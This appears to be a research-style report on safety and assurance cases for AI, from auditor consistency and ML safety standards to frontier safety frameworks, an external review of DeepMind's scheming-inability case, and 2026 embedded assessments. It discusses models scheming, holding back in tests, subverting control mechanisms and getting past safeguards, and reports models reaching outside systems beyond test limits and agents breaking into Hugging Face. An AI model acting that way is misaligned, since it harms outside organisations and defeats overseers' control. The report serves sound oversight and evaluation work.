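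### Would two auditors reach the same verdict?

Two people using their own judgement may reach different decisions about the same assurance case. This worry came up at a workshop in the German ExamAI project, where Adler and Klaes, of the research institute Fraunhofer IESE, discussed assurance cases for robots and other machines that use AI. They had proposed that assessors certify machines on the basis of assurance cases. The participants came from industry, statutory accident insurers, work-safety and standardisation commissions, and groups working on AI safety.

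The first difficulty Adler and Klaes report is the lack of objective criteria for accepting a case. Ideally, every auditor would reach the same result. One existing framework describes how to review a case but not when to accept it, and Adler and Klaes cite Graydon and Holloway's work as a reason not to expect confidence scores to help. Adler and Klaes don't record which participants raised the lack of criteria or how many agreed. Since the objection counts against their own proposal, they had little reason to exaggerate it.

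An experiment with one of the twelve confidence methods suggests that the worry is justified. Its developers asked 31 master's students to judge steps in arguments on a five-point scale, then to judge the same steps again later. A student's two answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the kind of argument. If one student's answers can differ by a whole point, the answers of two auditors from different firms could easily differ by as much. Experienced auditors may be more consistent than students, and they would judge a whole case instead of a single step. Giving ten auditors the same finished case would show how serious the problem is.

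Workshop participants also raised practical objections. A machine's manufacturer may need to base its case on its suppliers' cases, but suppliers want to keep their methods secret. A supplier could show only its conclusions and assumptions, but outsiders might know of counterarguments the supplier has missed, and they can't raise them without seeing the full argument. The retailer has the same problem with the developer of its language model. Adler and Klaes also note that auditing an AI-based safety function requires knowledge of both safety assurance and data science, and that people with a rich background in both are extremely rare.

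A checklist needs less reasoning, so it can be faster and cheaper. Two auditors would also be more likely to agree, because "Did the company run 3,000 tests?" leaves less room for opinion than "Did the company test enough?" But the British committee's complaint that people comply with lists without thinking applies here too. Adler and Klaes suggest a compromise in which regulation fixes the first steps of the argument and the high-level claims, and companies argue the rest themselves. Auditors could still disagree, but they would be judging the same claims.

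### When part of the system learns from data

Several industries already had safety rules for ordinary software, but those rules fit machine learning badly. Many safety standards assign each safety function a Safety Integrity Level (SIL) based on how much harm its failure could do, and the level determines which precautions engineers must take. At the strictest level, SIL 4, the target is one failure in every 10,000 to 100,000 times the function has to act. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of common image classifiers and similar models at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even after many of the usual precautions, which is at least ten times the highest rate SIL 4 allows.

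The standards also treat error rates differently from how people who train models do. They set numerical targets for random hardware faults but treat every software fault as systematic and prescribe ways to prevent it. If a developer reports "99.9% accuracy", the assessor therefore has no target in the standards to compare it with.

Adler and Klaes would have the developer first argue that ordinary software couldn't do the job, then limit the damage that a wrong answer can cause. A second, independent check can prevent much of that damage. If a model misses a pedestrian 1 time in 1,000 and a separate sensor misses her 1 time in 100, both would miss her only 1 time in 100,000, as long as nothing such as fog affects both. The developer then argues that it has reduced the remaining failures as far as is reasonably practicable and that their rate meets a stated target. Many assurance arguments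 for AI probably depend more on the independence of the second check than on the accuracy of the model.

Interviews and surveys show that engineers are still looking for suitable evidence. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) surveyed 49 practitioners, including 20 who worked mainly in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace. When asked about ways to check systems that use machine learning, 30 rated simulated test cases moderately or extremely promising, more than for any other proposal. But a promising method isn't yet adequate evidence, and a simulator can't include a hazard its programmers forgot. Henriksson, Borg and Englund's *Automotive safety and machine learning* (2018) concluded from interviews that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for cars, needed three adaptations before engineers could follow it for machine learning.

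Habibullah, Gay and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies about the software that lets a car perceive its surroundings, and found that they had difficulty writing requirements before testing. Without written requirements, an assessor has nothing to check the system against. Requirements can also be very demanding. One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, a software architect for driver-assistance systems, aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. By the zero-failure formula, showing this by testing alone would take about 34,000 years without a failure. A consultant on underwater vehicles, whose customer wanted autonomous operation at the press of one button, made the request more manageable by treating it as a project to divide into 250 testable parts.

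Healthcare had less to build on. *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics* (Nichol, Sankar and colleagues, 2023) noted that regulators and academics had proposed many principles for evaluating the safety of machine learning prediction software, but that no accepted practice existed. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* drew on interviews with 35 people about AI safety in healthcare. Five of them were developing regulatory standards, and researchers interviewed these five twice over nine months in 2019 and 2020 because the approach was still evolving. Developers at the time could not have got a settled answer about what evidence would be enough.

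### Developers, assessors and academics

Few researchers have put the same questions to developers, assessors and academics. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine of the 45 people invited: two software developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer, two assessors from a US federal certifying agency and two university researchers. They generally valued assurance cases for communicating about safety between disciplines, and complained about weak tools and a shortage of experienced people. Two assessors are too few to show how assessors as a group differ from developers. The ten interviewees in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn et al., 2023) likewise included one functional safety manager and one academic, and most of the ten built systems.

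A comparison therefore has to draw on separate studies with different questions, so it can only be tentative. The clearest difference is that academics have invented at least a dozen ways to calculate confidence in an assurance case, while practising safety engineers hardly use them. However, the most thorough critics of these methods are themselves researchers.

Assessors and standards bodies seem to care more about consistency, because they have to treat companies alike and defend their decisions. The engineers who build a system care more about whether the evidence helps them find faults in it. An open-ended search for defeaters suits the engineers, but it makes it hard for an assessor to explain why one company's 16 defeaters were enough and another's 20 were not.

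Researchers and regulators also differed over assurance cases themselves. By 2022, a NASA report had called the assurance case the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous systems, while the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention assurance cases. Adler and Klaes said that researchers had reached a consensus in favour of them, but that regulation and standards did not yet reflect it. Adler and Klaes also advocated assurance cases, and may have slightly overstated the consensus.

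No group in these studies claims that a good assurance case makes it certain that a system is safe. They disagree about who should judge the remaining doubt and by what rule.

### Who accepts the doubt that remains

*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a plan for studying an AI tool that supports ambulance services, states that developers and regulators generally negotiate what counts as "acceptably safe". The researchers therefore gave their own safety case the more modest aim of making the system's risks explicit. People have to judge what is acceptable because no test can determine how to weigh a missed cardiac arrest against an ambulance sent unnecessarily.

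In safety engineering, an assurance case is adequate when competent people who didn't write it have reviewed it and seriously tried to defeat it, and a named person with the authority to accept the remaining risk has done so. This standard is an inference from what practitioners report doing, since no single source states it in these words. It can still lead to bad decisions, because the reviewers may all miss the same flaw and the person who accepts the risk may want the product released.

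A name still matters, because "the company accepts the risk" lets everyone assume that somebody else has read the case. The person also needs to know what they are accepting. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a simple calculation that includes the chance that the argument itself is wrong:

$$R = P_{ok} \times R_{ok} + (1 - P_{ok}) \times R_{\neg ok}$$

Here $P_{ok}$ is the probability that the argument is correct, $R_{ok}$ is the risk if it is, and $R_{\neg ok}$ is the risk if it isn't. Suppose the manager is 90% confident in the case for the refund agent. If the case is right, the clean tests support a limit of 1 forbidden refund in 1,000 chats, which is £2,000 a day at 50,000 chats and £40 a refund. If it is wrong, the agent might pay one in every 100 chats, ten times as many, which would cost £20,000 a day. The expected loss is

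$$0.9 \times £2{,}000 + 0.1 \times £20{,}000 = £3{,}800$$

More than half of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, which a manager who signed for £2,000 would have left out.

The acceptance also needs a condition under which it ends. Adler and Klaes recommend attaching indicators to the claims and assumptions in a case, so that the company can check after release whether they still hold. If the retailer's case excludes furniture because staff handle those chats, the engineers could count how many furniture chats reach the agent anyway. If the count exceeds, say, 50 a day, the assumption has failed and the case goes back to the reviewers. The manager's signature doesn't cover the system until they finish.

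## Does the safety engineers' standard carry over to frontier models?

Outsiders can review a safety case for a frontier model much as they would one for a railway, but so far they have had little basis for accepting the doubts that remain. The best evidence comes from six reviewers who spent three months on a Google DeepMind safety case. They found gaps in most parts of the argument and no explanation of why anyone should accept those gaps.

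### Why developers took up safety cases

Makers of car electronics can follow a standard that ties the amount of safety work to the level of risk. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. A safety case suits developers in that position because they choose their own argument and then have to defend it.

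*Clear, Compelling Arguments* traces how safety cases spread to frontier AI. In 2024, two influential papers, one by Clymer and colleagues and one by Buhl and colleagues, recommended them because several safety-critical industries already used them. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic that year, and its researchers wrote templates for particular arguments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out how developers will test and control their most capable models.

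A developer can argue that its model can't cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model wouldn't try. Researchers call these inability, control and trustworthiness arguments. For the refund agent's £200 limit, the retailer could argue that the agent has no payment tool, that the payment software blocks larger sums, or that the agent reliably follows the policy.

Inability arguments get harder to make as models improve. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that new models might help somebody make biological weapons, according to the November update by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*. The three companies added safeguards, so the argument for release came to depend on how well those safeguards work. The update also reports that skilled attackers still got past models' safeguards about half the time when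 they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt would be enough to produce that result:

$$1 - (1 - 0.067)^{10} \approx 0.5$$

A developer could therefore report truthfully that its safeguards stop 93% of attacks, even though anyone who tries ten times has about an even chance of getting past them.

Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of 2025. They said that the industry had adopted safety cases inconsistently, and that people still disputed whether safety cases suit general-purpose AI at all. They also cited an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in the real world. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) still found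 only a few developers using safety cases, and only for some risks.

### What the frameworks ask developers to show

Most frameworks contain some version of an if-then rule, which requires the developer to have safeguards of a stated strength if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. A developer can satisfy the rule by showing either that the model is below that level or that the safeguards are strong enough.

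Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The four best-known developers asked for rather different things in the versions they rated:

| Developer | What the framework asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safeguards that make it highly unlikely that realistic attackers can consistently get catastrophic help | The equivalent standard for its next, more dangerous class of models |
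| Google DeepMind | An acceptable result, before external release, when it compares the model with its critical capability levels | What counts as "severe harm" |
| OpenAI | Resistance to attacks, monitoring of use, and access limited to trusted users | How likely a severe harm may be before it is unacceptable |
| Meta | Measures that reduce risk to "moderate levels" | What counts as moderate |

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%, Google DeepMind at 20% and a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

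Companies scored especially low on explaining in their frameworks how they will know that their safeguards are sufficient. None scored above 25% on proof that its safeguards against misuse are as strong as required, and none set a measurable target, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. Amazon did better on protecting models from theft, scoring 50%, because it uses mathematical proofs to check some of its security measures. Only OpenAI and G42 described any outside check on misuse safeguards, and both left it optional.

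Developers may have more evidence than these scores suggest, because Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks and not the reports that companies publish with each model, where most evidence about a particular safeguard would appear. A framework written before a model exists can't prove that the model's safeguards work, but it can specify what proof the company will accept. By this count, almost none of the frameworks do so in terms that an outsider could check. Similarly, a retailer's policy might promise "appropriate" limits on refunds without giving a figure such as £200.

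The ranking deserves less weight than the gaps. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped G42 write the framework that ranked third, and they acknowledge that reasonable people might score some passages differently. They also rated a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

### Six reviewers and one safety case

A model schemes, in the sense used here, if it covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm in this way when the company used it internally. According to the first premise, a model could cause such harm ($H$) only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans ($S$) and a basic awareness of its own situation ($A$). According to the second, tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least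 one of these abilities:

$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A$$

If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind had to show only that the model lacked at least one of the two abilities, so it didn't need to know the model's goals. If DeepMind were 80% confident that the model lacked each ability, and the two judgements were independent, it could be 96% confident that the model lacked at least one ($1 - 0.2 \times 0.2$). But if there were also a 10% chance that a shared problem, such as the model holding back in tests, made both sets of results worthless, the tests would support only about 86% confidence ($0.9 \times 0.96$).

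*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an external review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, which leaves probabilities until last. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project started and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers worked mostly from published documents.

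They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody would adopt a colleague's view. Their pooled lists already included many of the problems that they later documented in detail. They then checked what the case covered and whether each step followed. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument and criticised each other's work. The team also searched for counterexamples, read the literature that DeepMind cited, weighed the test results, and built arguments for the opposite conclusion.

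The safety case's diagram states that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text mostly discusses harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind intended the broader claim. DeepMind didn't define severe harm in the case, and in another paper it left the exact threshold to society. That is a reasonable view of who should decide, but a reviewer can't check a claim with an undefined term. The reviewers therefore chose their own threshold of about $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal" use meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

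It was also unclear which system the case covered. The reviewers outlined a realistic internal system with 11 components, including memory, software tools, monitoring and the people who review the language model's work. They said DeepMind's tests examined only one component, the language model. Similarly, a refund agent that has no information about a customer when the engineers test it may have access to a good deal once the retailer connects the order database.

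DeepMind expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers objected that this limit didn't depend on anything measurable. The case also relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers work hard to improve because a model that understands its situation is more useful. The review took three months, so if the case had taken effect when the review began, it would have had one month left when the review ended. Six people working full time could do four person-months of work in about three weeks, if the work divides neatly, but that covers only one round of criticism and leaves no time for the developer to reply.

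DeepMind supported its first premise, about stealth, partly by claiming that people under normal workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. It labelled the evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it released faulty software that sent over four million orders in 45 minutes.

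CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the claim about people. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both cases show that ordinary oversight can fail badly, which counts against the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram. But because both were accidents, they don't directly show that a model could cause severe harm by scheming without unusual skill.

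For each set of results, the reviewers asked how much more likely those results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in use. The first claim can be true and the second false, because a model that has an ability may still fail tests that are too narrow, just as the refund agent could pass tests that left out furniture. The reviewers gave these judgements in words because they thought the inputs to a calculation would be too subjective and the test results too dependent on one another.

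### The arguments for the opposite conclusion

The reviewers built three counter-cases, each an argument that some essential part of DeepMind's case was unjustified.

The reviewers' first criticism concerned the evaluations. They said DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best in the tests, that its tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range, and that its tests of stealth overlapped more than their number suggested. More fundamentally, the tests recorded what the model did, while DeepMind was claiming that the model lacked an ability. The reviewers drew on experience in other safety-critical industries to argue that behavioural tests of a system nobody can see inside are never enough by themselves for a decision with such high stakes. This problem is common to claims of absence, and it would apply to any developer's argument that its model lacks an ability.

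The second counter-case was about human oversight, which DeepMind assumed in its argument without explaining how it would work in practice. DeepMind compared the model with a human employee, but an AI system can work faster, produce more than people can read, and repeat the same error in many places at once. People reviewing its work may also get tired or trust it too readily.

In the third, they argued that tests of a finished product can't justify release without evidence about how the company built it and manages safety. Aviation, car making, nuclear power and medicine all require both kinds of evidence. DeepMind had published detailed evaluations but little about the surrounding process, such as a hazard log or a method for deriving safety requirements. The company may have had these documents internally, but the reviewers didn't have them.

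DeepMind itself listed several defeaters and called them important, while maintaining that the case would hold for the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind accepted the residual risks. But DeepMind neither estimated those risks nor explained why they were acceptable, and the reviewers held that nobody can accept the residual risks of a case whose defeaters remain unmitigated. The case falls furthest short of safety engineers' expectations here, because their practice allows doubt to remain only if someone with authority knows what it is and accepts it for a reason.

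DeepMind also gave no estimate of its confidence in the main claim. The reviewers didn't supply one either after four person-months of review, because they thought an estimate is most useful once the logic is sound and the defeaters have been dealt with. That order of work follows from Assurance 2.0. An estimate would probably have added little, since a manager who learns that an argument has unresolved gaps doesn't need to know whether to be 40% or 60% confident in it.

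The reviewers concluded that the case had "important gaps and shortcomings" when measured against the rigour a release decision would require. They attributed these to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind, and praised the company for publishing its tests and an unusually explicit argument. They did not find that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by scheming.

Some of the safety engineers' criticism is harsher than the evidence requires. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is useful for finding faults but a poor way to judge how serious they are. They also held the case to the standard for a release decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used it to make one. The model's documentation cites the case, but DeepMind's later framework describes the company's work on misalignment as exploratory. They counted the "or" in DeepMind's argument as a breach of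 the rules for structuring a case, although the inference is valid and a second, separate way to be right can strengthen an argument. Their complaints about undefined terms, unresolved defeaters and the inference from tests to real use don't depend on any of these choices.

### An attempt to put a figure on confidence

A year before the review, Barrett, Fox and colleagues had tried to measure confidence in a different safety case, using a template for arguing that releasing a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". One part of the template depends on the company taking the model offline within a week if somebody uses it for a new kind of cyberattack. To do this, the company has to notice the attack, revise its safety case and switch the model off. The evidence for the last step is a successful test of an emergency procedure, and the defeater is that executives may not follow the procedure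 when it would cost them money.

To estimate how likely such defeaters are to hold, the team adapted the Delphi method. In a normal Delphi study, human experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Here, the team replaced the human experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose answers changed little between rounds.

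| Reason to doubt the cyber safety case | Estimated probability | Spread over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own data undermines the evaluation | 73% | ±4 points |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% | ±6 points |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% | ±5 points |
| Combined test scores miss real abilities | 68% | ±5 points |
| Developers have reasons not to shut the model down | 67% | ±6 points |
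| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% | ±4 points |
| The developer can't see how others enhance the model | 62% | ±7 points |
| The model schemes during testing | 19% | ±5 points |

If these eight probabilities were correct and independent, the chance that none of the doubts holds would be about 1 in 3,700. That figure is too pessimistic, because some doubts overlap and the team expected developers to deal with most of them before using the template, but it still shows how far a template is from a finished case.

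The spreads measure how much the answer changed when the team repeated the whole procedure, so they don't show how far human specialists would disagree. The team regarded the small spreads as a sign of consistency, which they are, but fifty copies of one model share the model's errors, so their answers can be consistent and still wrong.

The team first tried the procedure on 100 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and reported that it was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters on that set. Its answers differed most from the forecasters' on fast-changing political and organisational developments. Whether executives will shut down a profitable model is a similar question. The copies' answers also tended to differ more from one another on questions they got wrong, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.053$).

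Even good estimates might not be precise enough. The team took a fragment of the case with seven components, all of which had to be true, and asked how confident a developer must be in each to reach 95% overall. If the components are independent, the answer is 99.3%:

$$0.993^7 \approx 0.95$$

That allows 0.7 percentage points of doubt per component, but the estimates in the table moved by 4 to 7 points when the team reran the procedure. A case with 50 such components would need about 99.9% confidence in each. The team concluded that numerical confidence was hard to achieve but that trying to estimate it could improve a safety case. They noted that supporting a claim with several different arguments might get around this problem, an idea DeepMind's case also used.

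### Is a weak safety case better than none?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, argues that AI researchers took the name and the justification of safety cases from other industries but left out most of the method. Engineers in those industries start a safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. Frontier safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and not merely because test flights didn't crash.

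If they are right, the record of safety cases in nuclear power is weak evidence of the value of safety cases for AI. That record reflects a whole way of working, so it can't justify a document that a company writes at the end. The third counter-case against DeepMind rests on much the same objection. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to write safety cases for training runs would partly address it.

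Their method is also hard to apply to the worst risks. Safety engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. If the harm is human extinction, any probability above zero can seem to forbid release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan would use a British rule that a company must reduce a risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But the company can't apply that rule without estimating how much risk the next precaution would remove, and the confidence exercise suggests that such estimates would be very rough.

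Others doubt the whole approach. Ziosi and colleagues think safety cases lose value when risks are numerous, vaguely defined or hard to model, as many frontier AI risks are. They warn that relying on a safety case may create a false sense of safety, because it cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins, Habli and Morgan cite, thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could stop testing once it had a single convincing argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that this misreads the practice, because military safety cases in Britain continue after release. That answers the objection for safety cases done properly, but a company in a hurry may still stop testing too early.

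Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, in the versions that Stelling and colleagues rated, both let the company consider competitors' practices when it judges whether its safeguards are adequate. If one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, another can argue that its own release adds little risk. xAI put specific capability thresholds into a draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. A company that removes a threshold its own model has passed probably can't be relied on to write a demanding safety case without outside pressure.

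Supporters answer that people can at least examine a weak argument once a company has written it down. The DeepMind review is good evidence for this, because DeepMind stated its premises and the reviewers could look for counterexamples to one and weigh the tests behind the other. If DeepMind had published only its test scores and a sentence saying that the model posed no severe risk, the reviewers would have had far less to examine. Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe a similar case from another industry, in which an outside review found that a missile defence system might launch by accident. One person involved said the reviewers discovered this partly because, unlike the system's builders, they had no strong inclination to confirm that it was safe.

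This defence works only if somebody competent has the time and access to examine the argument, and if the company has to respond. A buyer who hears only that a model "has a safety case" may trust it more than the case justifies. Ziosi and colleagues worry about this false sense of safety. The published criticism also comes from a small group of people. Stephen Barrett was the lead editor of both the confidence exercise and the DeepMind review, and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI contributed to the review, the rating of the frameworks and the list of open problems.

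Public criticism may also discourage developers from publishing safety cases, a concern Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues raised about their own review. They recommend that developers publish what they can and show confidential evidence to trusted outsiders, with deeper access for riskier decisions. A developer that did this would expose itself to the kind of review DeepMind received, which a competitor could avoid by publishing nothing.

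## How have these views changed assurance practice?

In 2026 leading AI developers began to let outside assessors work inside their offices, and assessors began to state more exactly which claims they were checking. Practitioners had called for both changes in interviews. However, developers acted mainly after AI agents got into other organisations' computers, and the published evidence for a link to those incidents is stronger than for a link to the interviews.

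### Grading the audit

Evaluators and policy staff had complained that they couldn't interpret a result without knowing the access and effort behind it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit supports.

| Level | What the auditors can speak to | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best of current practice; the proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
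| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements; a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Methods and organisation that don't exist yet |
| AAL-4 | All of this, and whether the company has deceived them in any way that matters | Also not yet feasible; pilots would follow those for AAL-3 |

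For the refund agent, an auditor at the lowest level might rerun the retailer's test chats and accept its account of everything else. At AAL-2, the auditor would also sample refunds from the payment log and ask staff how they approve them. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be sure that the retailer wasn't keeping a second payment log. This absence claim about the company is about as hard to support as one about a model.

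The level describes the audit rather than the system, so an AAL-2 audit could give good grounds for believing that a model is dangerous. A customer who mistook "AAL-2" for a safety rating would think the audit assured more than it did, which is an example of the expectations gap.

Practitioners contributed to the proposal, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organisations that evaluate frontier models. Another contributor, Anka Reuel, co-wrote three of the studies based on interviews with evaluators and developers. Being listed did not commit contributors to every claim, and the proposal's summary does not trace the levels to any particular interview. The link between the levels and the interviewees' complaints is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one.

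### Narrower claims and older findings

Many interviewees thought that no test could show a model to be safe in general. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) accordingly treats an outside evaluation as evidence for particular claims about capabilities and safeguards. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) goes further and proposes that assessors build their work around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims.

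Apollo has since agreed to try this at OpenAI. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), "subversion" means a model's attempts to undermine the alignment of itself or its successors, or the mechanisms that control them. Apollo will assess four claims:

- training did not give the models an incentive to subvert;
- strong evaluations and simulated attacks do not bring subversion out;
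- the models have not attempted it during internal use;
- assessors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are much easier to work with than "the model is aligned", but they differ in how well anybody can support them. The second concerns only the tests people run, so Apollo can settle it. The third depends on how complete OpenAI's records are and how many of them Apollo can search. To assess the first, Apollo has to understand what the training rewarded, which no outsider could do from the finished model. All four could be true of a model that would attempt subversion in a situation that hasn't come up yet.

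Evaluators have made less progress on saying when a finding expires. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it, and published a summary on 22 October, when it was already three months out of date. Under the rule that Brundage and colleagues propose, the finding would have lapsed as soon as the expansion changed something the finding relied on. Readers can tell from the dates that they shouldn't treat the summary as a description of the current system, but they can't tell which parts still hold.

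### Checks before and after release

The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees wanted evaluators to keep studying models once they were in use. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine slow-changing things, such as safety culture, in depth at intervals, respond to new releases and serious incidents with special reviews, and monitor fast-changing behaviour automatically. The retailer could do the same by checking once a year how staff approve refunds, rerunning its test chats whenever the developer replaces the model, and counting forbidden refunds every day.

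Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* likewise recommends assurance throughout a system's life and better access for outside assessors after deployment. Product teams were already releasing systems to more users in stages, as in the retailer's 1% trial. The newer outside assessments of frontier models have mostly expanded instead to cover training and the developer's own use of a model before public release, so the interviewees' request is only partly met. This focus on earlier work makes sense because the most alarming failures of 2026 happened before release.

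Some of those failures happened during tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had reached real outside systems in two sets of cybersecurity evaluations, one run by the UK's AI Security Institute and one by the testing firm Irregular. Both evaluators had set limits on what the models should touch, and the models went beyond them. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of such tests, isolates and monitors them, and decides when to stop them. A test can therefore need its own assurance case, with a claim such as "nothing the model does in this test can affect anyone outside it".

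In September OpenAI proposed that safety cases come before frontier training runs. A safety case written for release comes too late if the model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. But a developer has no finished model to test before training, so the safety case has to rest on containment, monitoring and what happened with earlier models.

### Assessors inside the company

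For years, auditors had told researchers that companies decided how much auditors could see. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get much the same access as an employee to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one to March 2026. In that assessment, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

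In the summer, METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) documents the link to the incidents, reporting that Altman's promise came after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the field. Charnock and colleagues use the same attack to show what outside tests of a model can miss. Their argument doesn't rest on interviews with auditors, although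 Reuel is also one of the paper's eight authors.

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle. The table compares their recommendations with the unusually detailed terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | What Transluce agreed with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
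| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on those agents, and model alignment | OpenAI's alignment evaluations of trained models |
| How do they gather information? | The same access as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety case documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
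| How long does it last? | Continuously | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended |
| When does it happen? | All the time, with special investigations after serious incidents | From early December 2026 |
| What terms apply? | Agreed in advance, covering access, security, independence and legal protection | No payment from OpenAI, which approves the staff |
| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | A report that OpenAI can redact, with nothing on internal-only models |
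| Where do unresolved concerns go? | To a senior employee, then the board, and in the worst cases a government body | To OpenAI's executives, then the board's Safety and Security Committee |

The route for complaints comes close to the recommendation but does not extend to a government body. The restriction on internal-only models is a more serious departure, because Charnock and colleagues wanted embedded assessments largely because of the risks from models that developers use internally, and Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about those models. OpenAI's board committee will get the full findings, so people with the authority to act could still learn of a serious problem.

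### Who got in, and how far

Anthropic has given the deepest access so far. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR is in the highest of three access tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute in public.

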